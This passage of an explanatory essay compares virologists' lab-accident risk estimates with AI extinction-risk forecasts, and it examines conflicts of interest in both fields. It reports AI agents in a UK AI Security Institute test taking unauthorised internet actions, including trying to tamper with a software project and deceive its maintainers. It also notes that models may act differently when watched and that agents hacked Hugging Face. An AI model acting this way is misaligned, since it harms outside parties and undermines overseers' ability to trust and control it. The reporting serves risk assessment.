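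Small changes in a question can also change the answers a great deal. The latest respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. If researchers' answers about when a technology will arrive depend this much on phrasing, their answers about whether it will end humanity are unlikely to be more reliable.

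A newer and much smaller poll had similar results. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Nearly half also expected AI to be good for humanity overall.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to improve on surveys by having participants argue with one another. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how it brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, from June to October 2022. Participants were paid for persuading one another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) consider this the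 best exercise of its kind but think governments should ignore the results.

The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter gave 12 percent or more. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters, and the organisers reported that few participants changed their minds.

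The Forecasting Research Institute then chose 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them work on the disagreement together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Arguments about AI alone were therefore unlikely to settle them.

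The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. These figures, the institute's newest, come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years.

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
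|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Anyone who uses the estimate for 2100 first has to decide how fast AI will improve, and that assumption changes the estimate fivefold.

The same panel estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. The usual gap between the groups disappeared, with superforecasters slightly more worried. One explanation is that a smaller disaster has precedents. The forecasters mostly expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, both of which have happened without AI. For the larger disaster, they disagreed about whether smaller ones would first frighten governments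 into acting.

Track records could show which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more weight on superforecasters, since earlier research found that superforecasters outperform specialists. But they seem to have done worse on AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, a machine-written summary that deserves some caution, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to AI advances that later occurred, while specialists gave 24.6 percent, so both groups were too low. Neither result shows who is right about extinction, because someone can foresee what AI systems will be able to do and still misjudge whether people will keep control of them.

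### What developers and their employees report

The companies that build frontier AI know things about their systems that survey respondents don't. When they release a model, they usually publish a safety report called a system card. These reports mostly assess whether the model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability and describe the precautions against misuse. Such an assessment is more like a laboratory's biosafety level than its accident rate, because it concerns how much harm a system could do without estimating how often it will do any.

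Individual employees have been more willing to give probabilities. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 percent, which he called absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the interviewers found their subjects partly through personal contacts and say the group isn't representative.

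Many estimates put the risk at 10 percent, but they cover different outcomes and periods, so they don't amount to a consensus. AI Impacts' question includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. Hubinger means extinction within ten years. The institute's experts mean the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent within a decade would be about 1 percent a year, while 10 percent by 2100 would be about 0.14 percent a year. Rozell's 2015 complaint that the virologists' estimates used different units also applies to these estimates.

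IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* points out that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and that such a figure would normally trigger compulsory precautions. But the people giving these figures don't claim to have measured the risk. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it.

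Outsiders can't easily check what the companies know. In November 2026 the research nonprofit METR published a report on Anthropic after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks there. They concluded that AI development at the company, judged by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Lipsitch and Inglesby faced a similar difficulty when they asked for public accident records from each laboratory.

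### Should governments ignore the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that each fails for human extinction from AI.

No past event is similar enough to an AI catastrophe for forecasters to estimate the probability of one by counting precedents. People have tried using the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine and lose control of it.

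Another way to estimate the probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with asteroid size, and they can extend that pattern to impacts nobody has seen. No such pattern exists for technological progress or government.

That leaves personal judgement, which the two authors describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record might still be a reason to trust a forecaster, but they argue that it can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. If one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent, the second will overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million predictions to be 95 percent sure that the first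 forecaster would score better.

That number applies if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike, and about 100,000 would be enough. A simpler test would use only rare events. If someone gives a probability of 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, then by the 3/n rule that person is probably exaggerating. So this kind of error is detectable in principle, but the 300 events would have to resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough to be relevant, and their first objection was that no events do.

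They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate shows commitment to the cause. Officials then misread these estimates. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and that a guess doesn't provide one. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to forecast things that can be checked, such as AI's economic effects.

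Defenders of forecasting object to different parts of this. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses the two of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and doesn't require a list of past cases. This misses much of their point, since they accept that people can assign such probabilities and deny only that governments should act on them. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, makes the more practical argument that a numerical forecast, such as a 20 percent chance of an advance in AI, can be scored for accuracy, while "a real possibility" is too vague to be proved wrong.

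The hardest reply for those who refuse to estimate the probability to answer is that refusing is also a judgement. Suppose a hypothetical safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster whose damage officials value at $100 trillion. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.02 percent. Officials who reject the rule because of its cost are acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not they write down a number.

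Narayanan and Kapoor make judgements of this kind themselves. They say restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One reader asked under the essay how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain, and added that policies should also work if the risk is high. They also remark that Khan's 15 percent is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies a figure of roughly 0.015 percent. Their advice works well for measures that impose little burden and are useful anyway. It doesn't help with a burdensome measure that would be justified only if the danger is real, and people argue mostly about the burdensome measures.

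Another reader pointed out that it's unclear what "the risk if we do nothing" would mean for AI, a problem forecasters rarely discuss. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, because the asteroid comes regardless. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of business. Two forecasters who give different numbers may therefore be imagining different efforts at prevention.

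### Ten test runs out of 122

Incident data are one possible basis for a better estimate. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet, 19 in total. The most serious was an attempt to tamper with a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

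Ten out of 122 is 8.2 percent. This looks like an accident rate, and is far higher than anything in the virologists' records. The breakdown by model is more informative:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The average of 8.2 percent doesn't describe any of these models. It would have been higher if AISI had tested Mythos 5 more often and the others less, without any change in how the models behaved. The clean records of the other five don't prove they are safe, because by the 3/n rule 44 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 7 percent.

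AISI traced most of the actions in the nine Mythos 5 runs to a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left behind. Because one failure made others more likely, the runs aren't independent evidence, and counting the affected ones overstates how often the trouble started on its own. Fouchier's critics had the same worry about safeguards, that they could fail together.

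The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out the most the models could do. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task legitimately, though some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed. The tested versions were not on sale, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. If the 8.2 percent rate applied to ordinary use, a million such tasks a day would produce 82,000 unauthorised episodes a day, and someone would have noticed them.

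The count for past tests could also be too low. AISI discovered the problem through general security monitoring after some of the actions had taken place, and has begun checking earlier evaluations for missed cases. Undetected infections caused the same uncertainty in the laboratory records.

Even if we knew exactly how often an agent oversteps in ordinary use, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe we would still have to multiply that rate by the chance that nobody stops the agent, and then by the chance that the damage grows until it kills people on a very large scale. AISI's test provides some evidence about the first factor, but under special conditions. It provides a few examples for the second, in which people stopped the most serious attempts, though sometimes narrowly, and no evidence about the third.

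### Old errors and new ones

Researchers had at least tried to estimate the later steps for viruses. Both sides agreed on how a laboratory infection could become a pandemic, since flu has caused pandemics before and epidemiologists know how it spreads. Lipsitch could therefore put a range on the chance of an infection spreading, and Fouchier could say which parts of the reasoning he rejected. But people disagree even about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Hinton suggests engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people through conversation. Others doubt that an AI system would ever escape human control, so they put the last term close to zero however often agents misbehave in tests.

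The AI estimates are closer together than the virologists' were. The concerned and skeptical groups in the institute's study differed by a factor of about 170, while the virologists differed by a factor of at least 3 million. The smaller gap probably reflects the forecasters' method rather than greater knowledge. Forecasters who judge the whole question at once don't multiply a chain of reductions as Fouchier did, and few of them are likely to write down a number with ten zeros after the decimal point. The virologists' method was easier to criticize than a bare estimate of 10 percent because it included assumptions that critics could check.

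AI models change too quickly for years of records to be combined, a difficulty with no close parallel in virology. People working in BSL-3 laboratories were about as prone to error in 2010 as in 2004, so it made sense to add up seven years of records. To show with 95 percent confidence that an AI model oversteps in fewer than 1 percent of runs, a tester would need about 300 runs without an incident, and by then the developer may be selling a new model. In setting its own precautions, AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. The AI Impacts survey was 21 months old when it appeared, and its respondents had answered before any of the incidents of 2026.

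An AI agent, unlike a flu virus, may also behave differently because it is being tested. AISI could not determine when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they thought the situation was fictional. If they thought it was an exercise, the test may exaggerate what they would do in a real situation. A model that recognises tests could also behave better in them than it does elsewhere, and a clean record would then understate the risk, which is the more dangerous error.

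## How did virologists defend their own field?

Fouchier was judging his own laboratory when he put the chance of an accident at once in 33 billion years. He knew its equipment and staff better than any critic did, which is a reason to believe him, but he also stood to lose a research programme if governments decided it was too dangerous, which is a reason to be careful. Critics have raised the same conflict of interest against virologists generally, accusing them of describing the danger in whatever way suited the field. They have made this accusation about the ferret papers of 2011, the petitions of 2014, the first statements about the origin of COVID-19, and the field's response to the suspicion that followed.

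### The same virus, described twice

Fouchier first described his altered bird flu in alarming terms. In September 2011, the newspaper of the Malta conference quoted him as saying that it spread through the air as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he told the journal *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In late February 2012 he told a public meeting in Washington that it did not yet spread like a seasonal or pandemic strain. Cohen (2012), in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, compared these accounts. Fouchier did not respond when *Science* asked him about the discrepancy.

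At the Washington meeting, Fouchier also gave some of the data. The virus had reached three of four ferrets in neighbouring cages. Ferrets that caught it through the air produced less virus than ferrets with seasonal flu, and produced it more slowly. Of eight animals infected through the nose, one became severely ill and none died. Fouchier argued that a contagious H5N1 would probably not make most people severely ill either, because ferrets that had already had seasonal flu were partly protected against it. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher at the University of Minnesota who sat on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), told Cohen that nothing beyond that animal model supported the claim and that plenty of real-life data contradicted it.

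Critics think Fouchier's account of the virus changed because his situation had, not because the virus was different. In 2011, a frightening result showed why the experiment mattered, but a few months later the fear it caused was the main obstacle to publishing it. The record fits this reading fairly well. His own data contradicted his claim about seasonal flu, and his reassurance about people went well beyond what experiments on ferrets could show.

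But other people had exaggerated too. ABC News reported that the airborne virus had killed all 40 exposed animals, when it had killed none. In a *Nature* comment of January 2012, Kawaoka pointed out that ferrets survived his team's mutant, which he considered no worse than the flu behind the mild pandemic of 2009. He wrote this after the board had asked for cuts to his paper, so he too had a reason to sound reassuring. Flu researchers also gave up time and results when they voluntarily stopped this kind of experiment in January 2012 and did not resume until 2013.

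### Why the board reversed itself

Before its first decision, the NSABB spent five and a half weeks on the manuscripts, exchanging hundreds of e-mails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked censoring a paper but came to think the work was too easy to repeat. In November 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to print the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. Four months later it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further corrections.

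NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the official reasons. The researchers had clarified their results and presented data that were not yet public. News about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild had also made knowledge of the mutations look more useful to officials who watch for dangerous strains. The majority now thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. The six dissenters read the same revised manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's viruses appeared to be as lethal as the original strain, and that the paper could soon help somebody misuse them.

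It is unclear how much of this was new. The revised papers had been reworded but contained no new data, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. Fouchier told the magazine that the board had misunderstood how lethal his virus was, and that the information had been there originally. Fauci also said that the exercise was mostly about clarifying old data. This is a respectable defence, since a committee that has misread a paper should change its advice, but it doesn't explain every vote. Seven members told *Science* after the Washington meeting that Fouchier's clarifications had not, at first sight, changed their views. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said that nothing in the revisions convinced him that the mutants were less virulent than wild H5N1.

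The board's options had also narrowed. Francis Collins, the NIH director, told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Withholding data might also endanger an international agreement under which countries such as Indonesia shared flu samples. Members who had wanted to publish the conclusions without the methods now had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several colleagues would still have preferred controlled access. Some members could therefore have changed their votes even though their view of the virus was the same.

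Osterholm thought officials had steered the outcome. In a letter leaked in April, he complained about the experts who told the board how easily others could copy the work. He said they did the same type of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka and would be affected by the decision. He also said nobody from frontline surveillance was there to test the claim that knowing the mutations would help surveillance. He called the classified security briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarised the letter and disclosed that Osterholm directs the centre that publishes the outlet.

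Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, answered Osterholm point by point. She had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and found no comments from him. She said officials from the Department of Agriculture and the World Health Organization had represented surveillance. Other members had told her the briefing was thorough, CIDRAP News reported in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Her answer on the missing independent expert was weaker, because Osterholm had asked for a specialist in the relevant laboratory technique who had no interest in the result, and she replied that the board itself consisted of experts chosen for their impartiality.

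The arrangement created a conflict of interest, even if nobody took advantage of it. The NIH had paid for both experiments, managed the board, and funded board members' research. Michael Imperiale, who voted to publish both papers, was asked whether members might have worried about offending their funder. "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind," he told *Nature*, adding that he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation preposterous. Nothing suggests that the NIH retaliated, but an advisory board can hardly reassure outsiders when its members have to consider the possibility.

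### The petitions of 2014

After the accidents in US government laboratories in the summer of 2014, scientists organised into two camps. The critics issued a joint statement (Cambridge Working Group, 2014), whose first signatories included Lipsitch and Inglesby, whose accident estimate appeared later that year. Two weeks after the critics' statement, the defenders responded as Scientists for Science.

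| | Cambridge Working Group | Scientists for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 14 | July 28 |
| First signatories | 18 | 36 |
| The experiments | Curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone has assessed the risks and benefits | Run laboratories safely instead of limiting types of experiment |
| Calculating the risk | Needed before work continues | Difficult to do accurately |
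| Next step | A new version of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists proposed rules for genetic engineering | A meeting under a neutral scientific body, with experts in risk assessment |

The critics came mostly from public health and epidemiology, with some microbiologists, lawyers and ethicists. Four of the 18 (Casadevall, Imperiale, Osterholm and Relman) had served on the NSABB during the ferret dispute, and had not all voted the same way. The defenders included Fouchier, Kawaoka and Andrew Pekosz, whose flu research the funding pause would soon interrupt. Thirteen more supporters joined within two days, including government scientists who signed as private individuals, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*.

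The defenders did not mention gain-of-function research. They said they were "confident that biomedical research on potentially dangerous pathogens can be performed safely". Almost nobody disputed this for most such research, but the critics had asked about a much smaller group of experiments. The defenders also thought the risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately, so it is difficult to see how they could be so confident about those experiments. They pointed to regulation, training and well-built facilities, which are reasons to expect few accidents but can't show that the remaining risk of a pandemic is worth taking.

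The critics also overstated the risk. They wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens happened more than twice a week in American laboratories. Yet the federal records that Lipsitch and Inglesby used later that year contain only four infections in BSL-3 laboratories in seven years. Most incidents evidently infected nobody, and a reader who took "incident" to mean "infection" would have greatly overestimated the danger.

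Scientists for Science were open about wanting to protect their profession. Their statement ends with a commitment to public health and to seeing that "the reputation of science in general, and microbiology in particular, is defended". Paul Duprex, one of the founders, said that he and his colleagues could either stay quiet or explain their work, and that others were making things worse by scaremongering. He later wrote in Boston University's *POV* that banning certain types of experiment was not rational. The group proposed the American Society for Microbiology, the professional society of the researchers whose work was in dispute, as one possible host for a neutral discussion.

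The two camps overlapped, however, and Imperiale signed both statements. In a comment included in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), he and a co-author who had also signed the critics' statement explained that they saw important benefits in the research, worried about its safety and wanted a discussion. Neither had supported a moratorium, although the critics' statement called for curtailing the experiments.

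### Public certainty and private doubt in 2020

After COVID-19 appeared, the debate turned from hypothetical accidents to a suspected real one. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter online in *The Lancet* supporting their colleagues in China (Calisher et al., 2020). They condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and wrote that scientists overwhelmingly concluded that the virus had come from wildlife. The signatories included Christian Drosten and Peter Palese, who had both signed the Scientists for Science statement.

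The letter's signatories declared no competing interests. But Peter Daszak, who had drafted and signed it, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. E-mails that the campaign group US Right to Know obtained later in 2020 show that he did not want readers to identify the letter with any one organisation. In June 2021 *The Lancet* invited the signatories to reconsider their disclosures and published a longer disclosure from Daszak.

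The letter was partly sound on the evidence available in February 2020. The virus's closest known relatives came from bats, so it was reasonable to conclude that it descended from a virus in wildlife. That didn't rule out an accident, because a researcher can catch a natural virus while collecting or studying it. The signatories condemned every suggestion of an unnatural origin as a conspiracy theory, which made it easy to dismiss an accident along with the wild stories about biological weapons. Readers needed to know about Daszak's interest to judge how much weight the letter deserved, although that interest doesn't make the natural-spillover hypothesis false.

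*The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2*, which Andersen and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020, used scientific evidence to argue that nobody had deliberately constructed the virus. The five authors observed that it attached well to human cells, but not in the way that computer models would have led a designer to choose. They found no sign of the genetic backbones that virologists normally use to build viruses. A coronavirus from pangolins had a very similar attachment site, which showed that nature could produce one. They conceded that it was currently impossible to prove or disprove the remaining theories, but in the next sentence they wrote, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible".

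They were less certain in their private messages, which came out through records requests and a congressional investigation. On January 31 Kristian Andersen, the lead author, had told Fauci that some features of the virus potentially looked engineered, but that this opinion could still change. The next day several of the authors discussed the question on a call with Fauci, Collins and other scientists, including Fouchier. Fouchier wrote afterwards that further debate about such accusations would distract researchers and do unnecessary harm to science, particularly in China. In early February Andersen wrote to his co-authors that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely" because researchers in Wuhan were already doing this type of work. Andrew Rambaut, a co-author, warned of the political consequences of accusing China. He suggested that they should be content to ascribe the virus to natural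 processes, since there was no evidence of engineering and they could not tell natural evolution from an escape.

Andersen and his co-author Robert Garry told a House subcommittee in 2023 that they had taken a laboratory origin seriously and changed their minds as evidence came in. The pangolin data support their change of mind about whether the virus was engineered. Scientists should also be free to consider an idea in private and then drop it. Critics also pointed to a large NIH grant that Andersen received in 2020, but he testified that reviewers had scored the application in November 2019, before anyone knew of the virus.

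Their reply is less convincing on accidents. The pangolin virus made deliberate design less likely, but it was much weaker evidence on whether a natural virus, or one grown repeatedly in cells, had escaped from a laboratory. If Rambaut was right that they could not distinguish escape from natural evolution, they had no basis for calling every laboratory scenario implausible. In April, a month after publication, Andersen was still writing privately that he was not fully convinced that no cell culture had been involved. He could consistently think it unlikely without excluding it. Although none of this shows where the virus came from, the paper gave readers a firmer conclusion than its lead author seems to have held.

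### A field under suspicion

By 2023 virologists were defending their profession as a whole. *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum et al., 2023), written by 156 virologists, called for a more rational public discussion. They argued that the available evidence favoured a natural origin for COVID-19, that gain-of-function methods had brought benefits, and that research on dangerous pathogens was already heavily regulated. They worried that new restrictions would leave the world less prepared for the next pandemic. The NSABB was then completing recommendations for broader oversight, which would mean more reviews and delays for many laboratories.

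The virologists' point about benefits is sound for most of virology, but it doesn't address the objections of critics such as Wain-Hobson, who oppose only the riskiest work. As in 2014, virologists defended a much broader range of research than their critics had attacked. Their assurance about regulation was also weaker than it sounded. The review system introduced in 2017 does not appear to have rejected any proposal outright, according to The New Atlantis. Officials did not consider EcoHealth's coronavirus research in Wuhan to fall under it.

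In *The Harms of Promoting the Lab Leak Hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 Origins without Evidence*, Alwine and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also written the 2023 paper, warned that the hypothesis was feeding an anti-science movement that endangered researchers and pandemic preparation. The New Atlantis, in a 2025 essay on how the virologists lost, put more of the blame on the profession, which had argued for years inside expert institutions but had never made a forceful case to the taxpayers who funded the experiments and would share the risk. Some virologists told the magazine privately that journals reward risky experiments over safer ones that would teach as much, a problem that existing policies did not address. The virologist Gustavo Palacios said publicly in 2024 that too much depended on individual researchers' judgement and that governments should write the field's safety norms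 into policy.

In August 2020, Imperiale and Casadevall, two of the best-known supporters of the research, conceded part of their opponents' case. They wrote that the critics' central argument had proved correct in one respect, since the world had been unprepared for a pandemic. They did not mean that research had caused it. But humanity's vulnerability to a pandemic had been one of the critics' main reasons for thinking the experiments too dangerous.

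### How much does self-interest explain?

The best available evidence comes from the two petitions. Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017), in *Disparate foundations of scientists’ policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, matched 378 signatories with the 19,257 papers they had published. They identified the signatories' co-authors, sorted the papers into eight research topics, and tested how well co-authorship and topic each predicted which petition a scientist signed. They also adjusted for factors such as country, gender and number of publications.

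Scientists who had worked mainly in virology or immunology were much more likely to side with Scientists for Science, even after the researchers accounted for the scientists' co-authors. Those who specialised in public health or evolutionary genetics were more likely to sign the critics' statement, but that link largely disappeared after the same adjustment. Having written papers with other critics was the best predictor of signing the critics' statement.

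Most signatories on both sides had no direct interest in gain-of-function research, according to Edelmann and colleagues. A virologist who studies a harmless virus, for example, would not lose a grant if governments banned the ferret experiments. The three sociologists therefore suggest that virologists supported the research because they knew the safety precautions and trusted them. That may be right, but the data fit another explanation equally well. Virologists without gain-of-function grants still depend on the same funders, journals and public goodwill as those who have them, and may feel that an attack on a colleague is an attack on the field. Because working in virology produces both knowledge of the precautions and loyalty to the field, comparing signatories' specialties can't show which of the two explains their support.

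It doesn't show that critics were more objective, either. Critics' signatures matched their co-authors' more closely than defenders' did, although co-authors may have chosen each other because they already agreed. Signatures are also a crude measure of opinion, as Imperiale's two signatures show. Some critics also wanted the money spent elsewhere. In NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014), Charles Stack, a charter member of the Cambridge Working Group, proposed spending it on surveillance in the field, a universal flu vaccine and vaccinating vulnerable people. This may have been excellent advice, but some of the grants would have gone to public-health researchers.

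Asking scientists about their motives doesn't help much. Bienzeisler (2025), in *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers*, surveyed 205 American and 174 German scientists about policy disputes during the pandemic and found that they overwhelmingly did not give selective advice to support political causes. This is evidence against the view that scientists generally act as lobbyists. But few people who give selective advice will admit it in a survey, and some won't have noticed that they do it.

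Comparing what the same person says to different audiences or at different times is more informative. Fouchier's expertise did not change between November 2011 and February 2012, and Andersen had the same training when he wrote to his colleagues as when he wrote for *Nature Medicine*, so expertise can't explain the differences in what they said. New evidence can, and outsiders can check how much of it arrived in between. Fouchier apparently had little, since he said himself that the information on lethality had been there from the start. Andersen's group had enough to justify changing its mind about engineering, but probably not enough to justify the sweeping sentence about laboratories.

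Neither case shows that virologists in general were dishonest. Even a sincere expert can call an uncertain result alarming when addressing people who might fund the work, and call the same result reassuring when addressing people who might stop it. Keim thought it might be too much to expect scientists to weigh the risks of their research coolly against what they gain by publishing it, and he criticised the government's 2012 oversight policy for not requiring review by disinterested people. Scientists for Science reasonably objected to leaving everything to outsiders, who may not know how a containment laboratory works. Reviewers could ask practitioners how the precautions work and let others decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They could also publish their disagreements, as the NSABB did in 2012 when it printed its six dissenters' reasons alongside the majority's.

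## Do AI researchers defend their field in the same way?

The virologists who altered bird flu said the work was safe, and most of the warnings came from people in other specialties. In AI, many of the loudest warnings come from the people who build the systems. Experts who call their own product dangerous are usually easier to believe because they seem to be speaking against their own interest. But people who warn about AI from inside the industry often own shares in it, and the rules they ask for would also bind their competitors.

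### What the builders asked for

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. All 1,134 people who had signed it at launch worked at companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they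 did not ask for a pause.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of signatures from the first evening:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares don't measure opinion among researchers, because a company's LinkedIn total can include sales and payroll staff. Senior staff signed at a much higher rate. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier*, and it shows that 267 signatories withheld their names.

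Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

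Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

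According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, other heads of AI companies replied within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, promised evaluators the same access, and said the companies did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction and mentioned his own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed outside auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control the outcome. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this does not commit him to any particular policy.

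### The calculation behind the warning

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed argument the same month, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Those from AI companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

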